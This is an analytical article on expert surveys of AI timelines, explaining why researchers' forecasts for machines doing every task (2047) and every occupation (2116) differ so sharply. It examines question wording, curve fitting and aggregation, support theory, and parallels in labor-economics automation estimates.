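# How question wording changes expert forecasts of AI timelines

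## The task question, the occupation question and the gap between their answers

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, usually the ability to do whatever people can do. No experiment can determine the date in advance, so people often ask the researchers who build AI systems. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals took the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). A randomly selected group answered the task question: when will machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. A smaller randomly selected group answered the occupation question: when will it be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply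 than human workers? Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later.

The gap is odd as well as large, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do all the tasks, it is hard to see what remains of the jobs. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal report on the survey, call the result surprising and admit that they do not know what explains it. If both questions are about the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers. If they are about different events, researchers may really expect those events to happen decades apart. The distinction matters because anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date for human-level AI has picked one of two available numbers.

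### Who answered

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two rounds, the team invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote individually to everyone whose contact details it could find from those six venues, around 20,000 people.

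The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people with strong views on AI risk. The team also paid respondents and sent a pre-announcement and many reminders. Before fielding the survey, the team asked test respondents to work through the questions aloud and explain what they took each one to mean. Careless drafting is the simplest explanation for a strange survey result, and the team had taken some trouble to rule it out with these tests.

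In 2023, 15% of the people contacted took part, against 17% the year before. That is low but fairly ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but lists of more than 20,000 names could expect about 10%. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and there is one sign of such a difference on timing. AI Impacts found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, these researchers also expect human-level machines sooner, by about 11 years on the task question in 2023. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date than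 2047.

Self-selection cannot explain the gap between the task and occupation answers, because both questions went to the same pool of respondents. To keep the survey short, the organisers sent most questions to a random share of that pool. There were 1,714 answers to the task question and 774 to the occupation question. Any bias in who chose to take the survey therefore affects both groups equally, apart from chance differences. Dropout does not explain the gap either, since 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and at least 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

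The organisers also randomly assigned each respondent one of two answer formats to use throughout. Some respondents gave probabilities by given years, and the rest gave years for given probabilities.

### What the two questions ask

The task question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a jury member. They were also to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use them for it, and to assume that human science continues without major negative disruption.

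The occupation question defines full automation of labor (FAOL) in two steps. An occupation is fully automatable once machines can do it without human help, better and more cheaply than human workers. The exception for jury members applies again, as does the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. FAOL is reached when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that people could build such machines for any occupation.

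Both questions use the same standard of comparison and the same price condition, rule out human help, and exclude jobs for which being human is itself a requirement. The unit changes from tasks in the first question to occupations in the second.

If HLMI arrives in 2047, machines will then be able to do each of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply than she can, including reading scans, deciding whether to operate, cutting, stitching, explaining the result to a family and correcting a junior colleague's technique. The hardest part of her job may be coordinating these tasks and knowing when to stop cutting and call for help, but that is also a task, so "every task" includes it. The conclusion also holds if we treat surgery as a single very complex task. The same argument applies to truck drivers, judges and novelists, so all occupations would be fully automatable as soon as HLMI arrives.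 Grace and colleagues say, a little more cautiously, that achieving HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already happened or to suggest that it is close.

If one event requires another to have happened already, the required event must be at least as probable by any given year. Anyone who accepts the argument about the surgeon should therefore think full automation of labor by 2047 is at least as likely as HLMI by 2047. The survey's combined forecasts are in the opposite order. The task forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The occupation forecast does not reach 10% until 2037, and in 2047 it is still well below 50%, which it reaches only in 2116.

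If anything, a small difference in phrasing makes the gap harder to explain. HLMI requires that machines can do the tasks, while full automation of labor requires only that someone could build machines to do the jobs. A very literal reader would consider the second condition easier to meet and would give an even earlier date for the occupation question.

However, there are differences outside the definitions. Only the task question included the assumption that science continues undisturbed. Respondents who got the occupation question first gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave a date for it, before considering all occupations together. Grace and colleagues sorted these suggested last occupations by category. Computing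 and mathematics had the most answers, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77, so many respondents had just been thinking about jobs similar to their own.

The random assignment thus compares two definitions, each together with its context. It gives strong evidence that the definition, the context or both affect the answers, but it does not show which.

### From three answers to a date

The years 2047 and 2116 are calculated from the survey responses, and a typical respondent didn't write down either one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) divides the calculation into fitting a continuous probability distribution to each person's response and then aggregating the distributions.

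Each respondent's answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. In the fixed-probabilities format, the respondent is given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and says in how many years the milestone will have each of those chances of having been met. In the fixed-years format, the respondent is given three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and states the probability that the milestone will have been met by each.

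Three points do not give a forecast for every year, so the analysts fit the cumulative distribution of a gamma distribution to them. This curve gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and its density at *t* years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). When *k* equals 1, the event has the same chance of happening in every year in which it has not happened yet. When *k* is larger, that yearly chance starts near zero and rises, which suits someone who thinks the event is very unlikely in the next decade but not in the one after. Because there are only two numbers to adjust and three points to match, the curve usually passes close to the points but not exactly through them.

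Fitting a curve also adds much that the respondent never said. For example, someone in the fixed-years format might give a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 23% within 50. A constant yearly chance of about half a percent matches these answers very well, and that curve reaches 50% after roughly 135 years. This becomes the person's median date, though the furthest year they considered was 50 years away. The problem matters more for occupations than for tasks, because the combined task forecast reaches 50% after 24 years, within the usual range of the fixed-years format, while the combined occupation forecast takes 93 years. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so none can represent the view that machines may never manage some occupations.

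Aggregation is the simpler step. For each future year, the analysts take the probability on every respondent's curve and compute the ordinary average. The averages form a new curve, the aggregate forecast, and the year in which it crosses 50% is the published median date. (Other ways of averaging exist, and they give other dates.)

Two imaginary respondents, Anna and Ben, each think HLMI has a constant yearly chance of arriving. Anna's median is 20 years and Ben's is 100 years. The probability that HLMI has arrived after *t* years is therefore 1 − 2^(−t/20) for Anna and 1 − 2^(−t/100) for Ben.

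| Years from now | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 7% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 41 | 76% | 25% | 50% |
| 60 | 88% | 34% | 61% |
| 100 | 97% | 50% | 73% |

The average curve reaches 50% when 2^(−t/20) + 2^(−t/100) = 1, which happens after about 41 years. By 60 years, the midpoint between 20 and 100, it already stands at 61%. Neither Anna nor Ben would put the 50% point at 41 years, since Anna thinks HLMI will very probably have been around for a while by then and Ben thinks it probably won't have arrived.

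The average curve is also more spread out than a single person's median would suggest. It reaches 10% after 5 years, almost entirely because of Anna's forecast, and 90% after about 232 years, because of Ben's. Something similar happens with the real answers. The combined task forecast for 2023 gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, four years after the survey. A minority of respondents who expect HLMI very soon can produce that figure alone, even if most of the profession doesn't expect it so soon.

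The same is true of late forecasts. If Anna's forecast stays the same and Ben's median grows from 100 years to 1,000, the combined median roughly doubles, from 41 years to about 83. Yet Ben's forecast for the next few decades has changed only modestly, since he already gave HLMI only a 25% chance by year 41. A group with a long tail of very late answers will get a late aggregate date even if most of its members expect the event much sooner.

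Curve fitting and averaging may therefore have inflated the gap between tasks and occupations. But they could not have produced it if the two groups had answered alike, because the analysts put both sets of answers through the same procedure.

Some very late answers can push a median date out by decades, but they have much less effect on the early end of the curve. When Ben's median goes from 100 years to 1,000, the average reaches 10% only about a year later, at a little over 6 years instead of a little over 5. In the real forecasts, the occupation question gives later dates at the early end too. Its 10% point is 14 years after the survey, compared with 4 years for the task question. A handful of respondents who gave very late dates may have added to the 69-year gap, but they can hardly explain all of it.

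### Four rounds of the same result

ESPAI has kept the wording of its task and occupation questions nearly identical since 2016. In every survey, the occupation date has been more than half a century later than the task date, so the gap is unlikely to be a one-off result.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
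| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from the 2025 journal report. Readers may see 2059 given as the 2022 round's task date, which is the figure AI Impacts first published. Grace and colleagues explain that small code changes and better data cleaning later shifted it by a year.

The team collected answers for the 2024 round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the project's own announcement, but the median dates in the table come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After they removed people invited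 by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. According to Portfolio, the researchers warn that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less and less at these venues. The organisers still say that the reason for the 56-year gap between the two dates is unclear, and that differences in definitions and in how the questions were asked may be part of it.

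The task and occupation dates have not moved together. Between 2016 and 2022, the task date barely changed, while the occupation date moved 28 years later. In the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, both dates moved earlier, the task date by 13 years and the occupation date by 48. Among respondents in the fixed-probabilities format, Grace and colleagues found both shifts statistically significant (p = .0001 for tasks and p = .0052 for occupations) using Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 does not seem to explain the shifts, because respondents from the two original conferences held much the same opinions as the rest.

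The gap in the last column of the table fell from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024 because both waits got shorter. In proportion, however, the gap has grown in every round. Measured from the year of each survey, the wait for full automation of labor was 2.7 times the wait for HLMI in 2016, 3.7 times in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

The 2023 survey contains a third, indirect estimate, which is much closer to the task question's answer than to the occupation question's. The organisers asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and then extended that pace into the future, ignoring any acceleration. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for the task question and 93 for the occupation question. Grace and colleagues also list several forecasts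 from elsewhere that rest on human judgment, including those of the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose median in 2023 was 2039, and the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave 2043. All are earlier than the occupation date, most by 70 years or more.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the occupation question than it appears. The outside forecasts concern artificial general intelligence or AI that transforms the economy, and the indirect estimate concerns progress within single areas of research. None of them required people to consider specific occupations, such as surgeon and salesperson, before answering. If people give earlier dates when asked about abilities than when asked about jobs, these estimates would agree with answers to the task question whether or not those answers are more accurate.

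### What the shaded bands measure

The published graphs show each combined forecast as a curve with a shaded band, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion. If the organisers asked the same question of a new sample of the same size, drawn from the same kind of respondents, the new average curve would probably fall roughly within the band. Many readers will instead take the band to mean that researchers are 95% sure the date lies inside it. The band became thinner between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues point out that this reflects the larger sample and not any convergence of views.

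The disagreement among respondents is far wider than the band. Grace and colleagues plot a random selection of individual curves on the same graph, and these spread over most of it. The respondents' own uncertainty is distinct from both the band and this disagreement. A separate chart shows it with a bar for each milestone, running from the year in which the combined forecast reaches 25% to the year in which it reaches 75%.

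The band also doesn't account for the 85% of invited researchers who did not take part, the possibility that the average researcher is wrong, or how different wording could change the answers. With ten times as many respondents, the bands around both curves would have been much narrower, but the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 would most likely have remained.

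## The first explanation: experts have no settled date, and the wording supplies one

Perhaps most AI researchers had no date in mind until they took the survey. They have impressions of how fast their field is moving, and when they have to name a year, they base it on whatever the question has just brought to mind. The words "task" and "occupation" bring different things to mind, so the years differ. On this view, the 69-year gap comes from the wording of the two questions and is little evidence of when either event will happen.

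### Why the two dates should nearly coincide

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports the 2016 round, calls the occupation question "logically similar" to the task question. Adamczewski writes that in principle we should expect the same prediction on both. The reasoning behind these remarks starts from the argument about the surgeon.

1. Every occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one large task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.
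2. Both questions concern feasibility, so slow employers, protective laws and customers who prefer people cannot delay full automation of labor.
3. So full automation of labor arrives no later than HLMI.
4. In the other direction, machines that can do every occupation can do practically everything that employers pay people to do, which covers nearly all the tasks in the definition of HLMI.
5. So HLMI cannot come much later than full automation of labor, and the two dates should nearly coincide.

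Step 4 is the weaker half of the argument, since people can do many things that nobody pays them to do. But the framing explanation hardly depends on it, because the survey answers violate step 3. Anyone who defends both dates has to reject step 1 or argue that respondents took "task" and "occupation" to mean something different (the second explanation of the gap).

The median dates have the two events in the wrong order in every round, and so do the dates for a 10% chance.

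| Round | 10% chance, all tasks | 10% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 |

The table in Grace and colleagues lists the median occupation date in 2016 as 2138, a wait of 122 years. Their text gives 2136, which matches the rounder 120 years in the summary of the 2016 report.

Different people gave the two sets of dates, and the occupation group was smaller each time, with 97 answers compared with 259 in 2016 and 202 compared with 461 in 2022.

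The answers show the same pattern before any curve fitting. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the fixed-years answers from 2023, the median probability for 20 years ahead was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations, and the means were 35% and 12%.

### One occupation later than every task

The forecasts for AI researchers concern one familiar occupation, which makes it much harder to defend the late date by saying that "all occupations" is an extreme condition. That defence relies on the idea that a single obscure job that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date, and that perhaps people who hear "every task" don't think of such jobs.

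In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 40 years, and a 50% chance of machines doing an AI researcher's job within 50 years. In the fixed-years format, the median probability was 30% for every task within 40 years and only 10% for the AI researcher's job within 50. The gap between the two milestones is even wider in the averaged curves. Grace and colleagues report the results by where respondents took their first degree. Those educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years but the automation of AI research in 109. Those educated in North America expected them in 74 and 124 years.

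The 2023 round gave the same order. In Grace and colleagues' chart of all milestones, automating the work of surgeons and AI researchers comes after HLMI. Automating AI researchers is second to last, before full automation of labor.

This is a sharper problem than the general gap between tasks and occupations, because respondents do this job themselves and know what it consists of: reading papers, writing code, designing experiments and judging which ideas deserve a month of work, all of which they would call tasks. Vanity may play some part. People also see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's, but a researcher who had those difficulties in mind when she answered the task question would have given a later date there too. Many respondents seem not to have thought of their own job until the organisers mentioned it.

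Similarly, Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 forecasts put a machine that solves a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, and a machine that does every task 24 years away. Both forecasts could be right, because HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers, who may be unable to solve those problems. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI research, which humans do every day.

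### Dates made up on the spot

Psychologists often distinguish between judgments people retrieve from memory and judgments they construct when asked. Constructed judgments depend on what is easy to think of at that moment, so small changes in a question can change them a lot.

Many respondents seem to construct their dates while answering the survey. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive. Grace and colleagues estimate that the median respondent spent 16 minutes on the whole survey, and the forecasts about tasks or occupations were only part of it. The typical answers are also very round, which suggests that respondents did not calculate them. In 2023, the median numbers of years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 5, 20 and 50 for all tasks and 40, 70 and 100 for all occupations.

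Still, in 2016, 31% of respondents said they had already thought about the timing "a lot" and another 8% "a great deal", while 33% had thought about it a little or very little. A useful test would be whether the gap shrinks among those who had thought about it most. If it doesn't, lack of prior thought cannot be the main cause.

The changes between 2022 and 2023 don't show that the occupation forecast is less reliable than the task forecast. The occupation date moved 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, but the occupation date was also much further away. The two forecasts changed by similar proportions. The wait for full automation of labor fell 35%, from 142 years to 93, and the wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24.

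### What happens when people first list the hardest jobs

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more specific mechanism in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

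P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where *s* stands for support. When someone splits a general description into specific possibilities, the total support usually goes up, because the list reminds people of cases that the general description left in the background. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. In one of their studies, participants judged the probability that a person chosen at random from the year's deaths had died of natural causes at 58% on average. Other participants judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%.

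Unpacking full automation into a list of occupations should make it look less likely and so push the forecast date later. Full automation by 2047 requires machines that can do every job, including the surgeon's and the AI researcher's, so it fails if even one job is left. Each hard job on the list is therefore a way for full automation to fail, and listing them raises the judged probability of failure.

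Suppose a respondent considers whether every occupation will be automatable 24 years from now. At first, "every occupation is automatable" and "some occupation is left" each have 10 units of support, so she gives full automation a 50% chance. She then thinks separately about surgeons, AI researchers and the job she considers hardest to automate, and the support for "some occupation is left" grows to 30 units. Her probability falls to 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. If she assumes that full automation has a constant yearly chance, this 25-point drop moves her median date from 24 years away to about 58.

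The order of the questions favored this effect, because respondents were asked about all occupations right after naming one of the last they expected to be automated and estimating when that would happen. The questions appear in this order in both the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) and AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. The answers suggest that respondents reused the date. In the 2016 fixed-probabilities format, the median answers for the last occupation were 50 years for a 10% chance of automation, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. For all occupations together, AI Impacts lists 50, 90 and 200 years, and Grace and colleagues list 50, 100 and 200.

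Unpacking seems to explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Explaining the whole gap would take an unusually strong effect. At the 20-year mark in 2023, the mean probability was 35% for all tasks and 12% for all occupations. For support theory to account for that difference, the support for failure relative to success must grow almost fourfold. With the median answers, 30% and 2%, it must grow about twentyfold. In the study of causes of death, the rise from 58% to 73% roughly doubled the odds. The comparison is crude, because averages of many people's answers don't behave like one person's. The surveys can't settle this, because everyone who got the occupation question had already gone through the list of jobs.

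Even if unpacking explained the whole difference, the later date could still be the more accurate one. Full automation of labor happens when the last occupation becomes automatable, so a careful forecaster should start from the date for the hardest job. The people who answered the task question weren't prompted to do this, so they may have forgotten the hardest tasks and given a date, 2047, that is too early. Support theory gives a reason to expect two different answers, but no way to tell which is closer to the truth.

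### Undefined or divided

Adamczewski suggests in a footnote that part of the spread in expert forecasts exists because answers are so sensitive to wording, and that "purists might wish to say that expert opinion is undefined or unstable." Reports on these forecasts usually treat a wide spread as disagreement between researchers who expect human-level machines soon and those who don't.

If opinion is unstable, a researcher has a date in mind at any given moment, but it changes easily. If it is undefined, she has no date in mind before the question, only a tendency to answer differently depending on the wording. In that case the survey has no hidden opinion to measure, and a larger sample or a better way of averaging will not uncover one. Adamczewski considers the point "rather philosophical" and combines the answers to both questions anyway, because readers need a usable result.

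His own charts also contain some evidence that researchers really disagree. For the years 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves for full automation of labor fall into two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. He finds no such split for HLMI in any year. The two answer formats may have added to the split, but it suggests that the occupation wording changed some people's forecasts greatly and others' hardly at all, or that it revealed a disagreement that the task wording hides. If the occupation wording had simply made everyone more cautious, we would expect one cluster at a lower level. So "undefined" may describe only some researchers well.

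### The reply that different people answered

No respondent in these surveys answered both the question about tasks and the one about occupations, so the inconsistency between the two groups' answers does not by itself show that any individual's views are inconsistent.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contains a version of this reply about a different pair of questions. One group gave a median probability of 5% that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that this will happen through human inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. AI Impacts suggests that the result could be noise, since separate random groups answered and "there is no logical requirement that their answers cohere." It also mentions the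 known tendency to find a vivid, specific story more likely than a general one.

Noise was a reasonable explanation in 2022, when the groups gave only 149 and 162 answers. In 2023 the groups had 1,321 and 661 members, and the medians were again 5% and 10%. Noise is an even weaker explanation for the gap between tasks and occupations, because the samples are large and the gap has appeared in every round.

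Random assignment also supports a stronger conclusion than the one in the reply. Among 2023 respondents in the fixed-probabilities format, at least 85% of the task group put the 50% point no more than 50 years away, and at least half of the occupation group put it 70 or more years away. Because the questions were assigned at random, about the same shares of the whole pool would have given these answers if asked. Shares of 85% and 50% must overlap by at least 35%, so at least that share of the pool, give or take sampling error, would have said 50 years or less to the task question and 70 years or more to the occupation question. Each of these people would have reversed the order in step 3 by 20 years or more. The true share could well be larger, since 35% is the smallest possible overlap.

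Some individuals may also have given inconsistent forecasts. The occupation group answered several linked questions, and in 2016 those who took their first degree in Asia forecast 109 years for the AI researcher's job but 104 for all occupations, which include AI researchers. Averaging cannot produce this order if each person's curves are consistent. The evidence is weak because there were perhaps 30 of these respondents, and skipped questions or poor curve fits could account for the five-year difference.

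The reply is partly right, because a researcher who would give two incompatible dates on separate occasions might notice the conflict if she saw both questions on one page, and correct one of them. The surveys cannot show how many would do so, or which date they would give up. The overlap calculation also assumes that people read both definitions as written. If they took "every task" to mean something narrower than "any occupation", a third of the pool could give those two dates without contradicting themselves.

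## The second explanation: the two questions ask about different things

In everyday speech, a job is often more than the tasks it includes. A task is something one person can hand to another with instructions, such as stitching a wound. A surgeon also decides which patients to operate on and notices when the plan for the day is wrong. Respondents who used the words this way could sensibly expect machines to do every task by 2047 but not every job until 2116, because they were answering two different questions.

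One comparison within the 2023 survey supports this reading. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when AI could take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, carry out the study and write a paper fit for a leading conference, all without further human help. The combined forecast was 19 years. The forecast for an AI researcher's whole job was later even than the 24 years for HLMI. Respondents were in the sample because they had published such papers, yet they expected a machine that writes papers well before a machine that could replace them. That is a reasonable thing to believe. In the paper-writing task, somebody else supplies the research question, while a researcher has to find good questions and abandon bad ones. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the paper-writing machine doesn't have to be cheaper than a human.)

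The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, proven forecasters and the public. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, criticizes the wording of one LEAP question. In the comments, the critic cited the 69-year gap as a sign of how much wording matters. A LEAP report author, not speaking for the institute, replied that "tasks = occupations is reasonably disputed", but granted that framing could also contribute to the gap.

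The survey's own definitions leave less room for dispute, since machines that do every task can also do every job. The definition of full automation of labor even refers to an occupation as "the task" that machines would do. So the second explanation holds only if many respondents overlooked the definitions and understood the questions differently.

### The missing assumption about science

Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so a respondent who fears a world war or a ban on AI research could give a later date for occupations without contradicting themselves.

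How likely would disruption have to be? Suppose both groups expect the same constant yearly chance of success, with a median of 24 years, and the occupation group also expects a constant yearly chance of a disaster that ends progress for good. If λ is the yearly rate of success and *d* the yearly rate of disaster, the probability of success within *t* years is

λ / (λ + d) × (1 − e^(−(λ + d)t)).

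This probability reaches 50% after 93 years, the forecast wait for full automation of labor, when *d* is just under 3% a year. Respondents would then have to think that a permanent end to scientific progress is about as likely as HLMI, and that such a disaster has a 50% chance of happening within 24 years if nothing else comes first.

Even that much pessimism would not reproduce the early part of the forecast. A disaster has little time to happen in the first few years, so the 10% point would move only from about 3.6 years to 3.9, whereas the actual 10% points are 4 years for tasks and 14 for occupations. The survey's 39 questions about specific tasks also lacked the assumption about science, yet the latest of those forecasts, for a long-unsolved problem in mathematics, was only 27 years. The missing assumption probably added little, if anything, to the gap.

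### What respondents had just been asked

In AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, the task question opened the first of seven parts, and questions about specific tasks didn't appear until the fifth. But the occupation question came right after the questions about five individual jobs.

The first explanation treats this sequence as something that distorts judgment, but it could also be information about what the organizers mean. If they ask for the hardest job to automate and then ask about all occupations, they clearly want the hardest job included. They don't ask for the hardest task before the task question, so a respondent may reasonably suppose that they care about tasks in general and would count HLMI as achieved despite a few odd exceptions.

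Both explanations predict that respondents would give an earlier date for occupations if the organizers dropped the five jobs, and a later date for tasks if the organizers first asked them to name the last task. An experiment on question order would therefore show how much of the gap comes from the earlier questions, but not whether those questions changed respondents' judgment or their understanding of the question.

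In the fixed-years format, the two blocks also differed in their latest date, which was 40 years away in the task question and 50 in the occupation questions. Grace and colleagues explain that this began as a mistake in an earlier survey and that they kept it for consistency. This difference can't have caused the gap, because respondents in the fixed-probabilities format never saw those dates and their answers show the gap too.

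The jobs that respondents named as among the last to become automatable are the best available evidence of what they thought the occupation question was about. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers using the job families of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. These were the five most common:

| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
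| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Most of these jobs mainly involve thinking, judging or inventing. The top five don't include construction, repair, cleaning, farming, law or social work. Each of those job families got at most 39 answers, although the manual ones could add up to a fair number. Computing and mathematics may have come first partly because respondents had just been asked about AI researchers, or because people think their own work is especially hard. Either way, the answers suggest that many respondents thought about intellectual difficulty when considering the limits of automation.

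### Physical work and adoption

In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues offer two further guesses based on their interviews with people who tested the questions. Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Or they may have taken full automation of labor to mean that employers actually use the machines. The journal version leaves out both guesses.

The last-job answers and the forecasts for specific tasks make physical work a weak explanation for the later occupation date, though it might explain a delay of a decade or so for some jobs. If people who heard "every task" pictured only what a computer can do at a desk, the occupation date would be later by however long robots need to catch up. But the same survey suggests that AI researchers don't expect robots to need very long. They gave 17 years for a machine that can install the electrical wiring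 in a new home, 7 years less than for HLMI, and they expected machines to fold laundry within a decade. The journal report's chart of milestones shows truck drivers becoming automatable by about the mid-2030s. Surgery, which demands skilled hands, has a later date than HLMI, but so does AI research, which demands hardly any manual skill.

Adoption could explain a much larger delay. Even if a machine could do a priest's or a kindergarten teacher's job better and more cheaply, people might still want a human. Someone who took "full automation of labor" to mean that no employer anywhere pays a person to work could reasonably answer 200 years, or never. "Full automation of labor" suggests this reading more than "high-level machine intelligence" does, and so does the rest of the question wording. In the fixed-years format, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that HLMI "exists" by a given date,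 but that full automation of labor "will happen".

Suppose 46% of the occupation group misread the question as being about adoption and gave full automation practically no chance in the next century, while the other 54% answered exactly as the task group did. If the task group's forecast has a constant yearly chance, the combined forecast would reach 50% after about 90 years, close to the actual 93. This would also fit the cluster of forecasts near 0% that Adamczewski found for the year 2100. The fit is worse in the early years, because the combined forecast reaches 10% after 7 years, while the actual forecast takes 14.

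The instructions also make such a widespread misreading less likely. Both groups read "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the occupation group got a second reminder when asked to name the last job. But a short reminder may not be enough. LEAP's scenario instructions go further, listing regulation, social norms and slow integration as things that could keep AI from being applied to tasks it can do. Nobody knows how many ESPAI respondents would have changed their dates after reading a list like that.

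### The same choice of unit in labor economics

Economists had their own argument about tasks and occupations, and it changed their results by a factor of five.

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how many American jobs computers could take over. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They used these labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples and gives a probability for each new case. Its inputs were O*NET's ratings of how much each occupation requires traits such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to 702 occupations. Those with a probability above 70% of being automatable accounted for 47% of US employment.

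*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the experts judged whole occupations, so everyone with the same job title got the same probability. According to the American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence*, restaurant servers were labeled "not automatable", but the finished model gave them a 94% chance of automation. The Forum also objects that choosing 70 occupations on which the experts felt confident does not remove an error that they all share.

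Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities but added a survey of workers about what they do in their jobs. They estimated how the risk of automation varies with those activities, then calculated a risk for each worker. Two bookkeepers could therefore get very different results if one spent half her time with clients. Using the same 70% threshold, Arntz and colleagues found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 OECD countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. They say the figure is lower mainly because occupations labeled high-risk often still contain many tasks that are hard to automate.

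The economists' estimates also depended on the unit of analysis, but in the opposite direction. Economists who rated whole occupations found more automation than those who looked at tasks, whereas AI researchers expect occupations to take much longer to automate than tasks. The words "task" and "occupation" therefore can't have a fixed effect on how automatable work looks. In both cases, the lower estimate came from considering the work in more detail. Arntz and colleagues examined the activities within occupations and found some that machines could not take over. The ESPAI occupation group thought about five particular jobs, while the task group thought about "every task" with no examples. The parallel is loose, because the economists were estimating shares of existing jobs and the survey asked for dates.

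### When one weak task spoils the job

More recent economic models explain why a job can be harder to automate than its tasks suggest. Many build on a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer on what economists call the O-ring model, after the small rubber seal that failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The quality of the product is the quality of each step multiplied together:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

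If the quality of a 20-step job is the product of the quality of each step, the result is 82% when a machine does every step at 99%, and 50% when it does 19 steps perfectly and one at 50%. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook, for whom following most of the steps in a recipe is not good enough.

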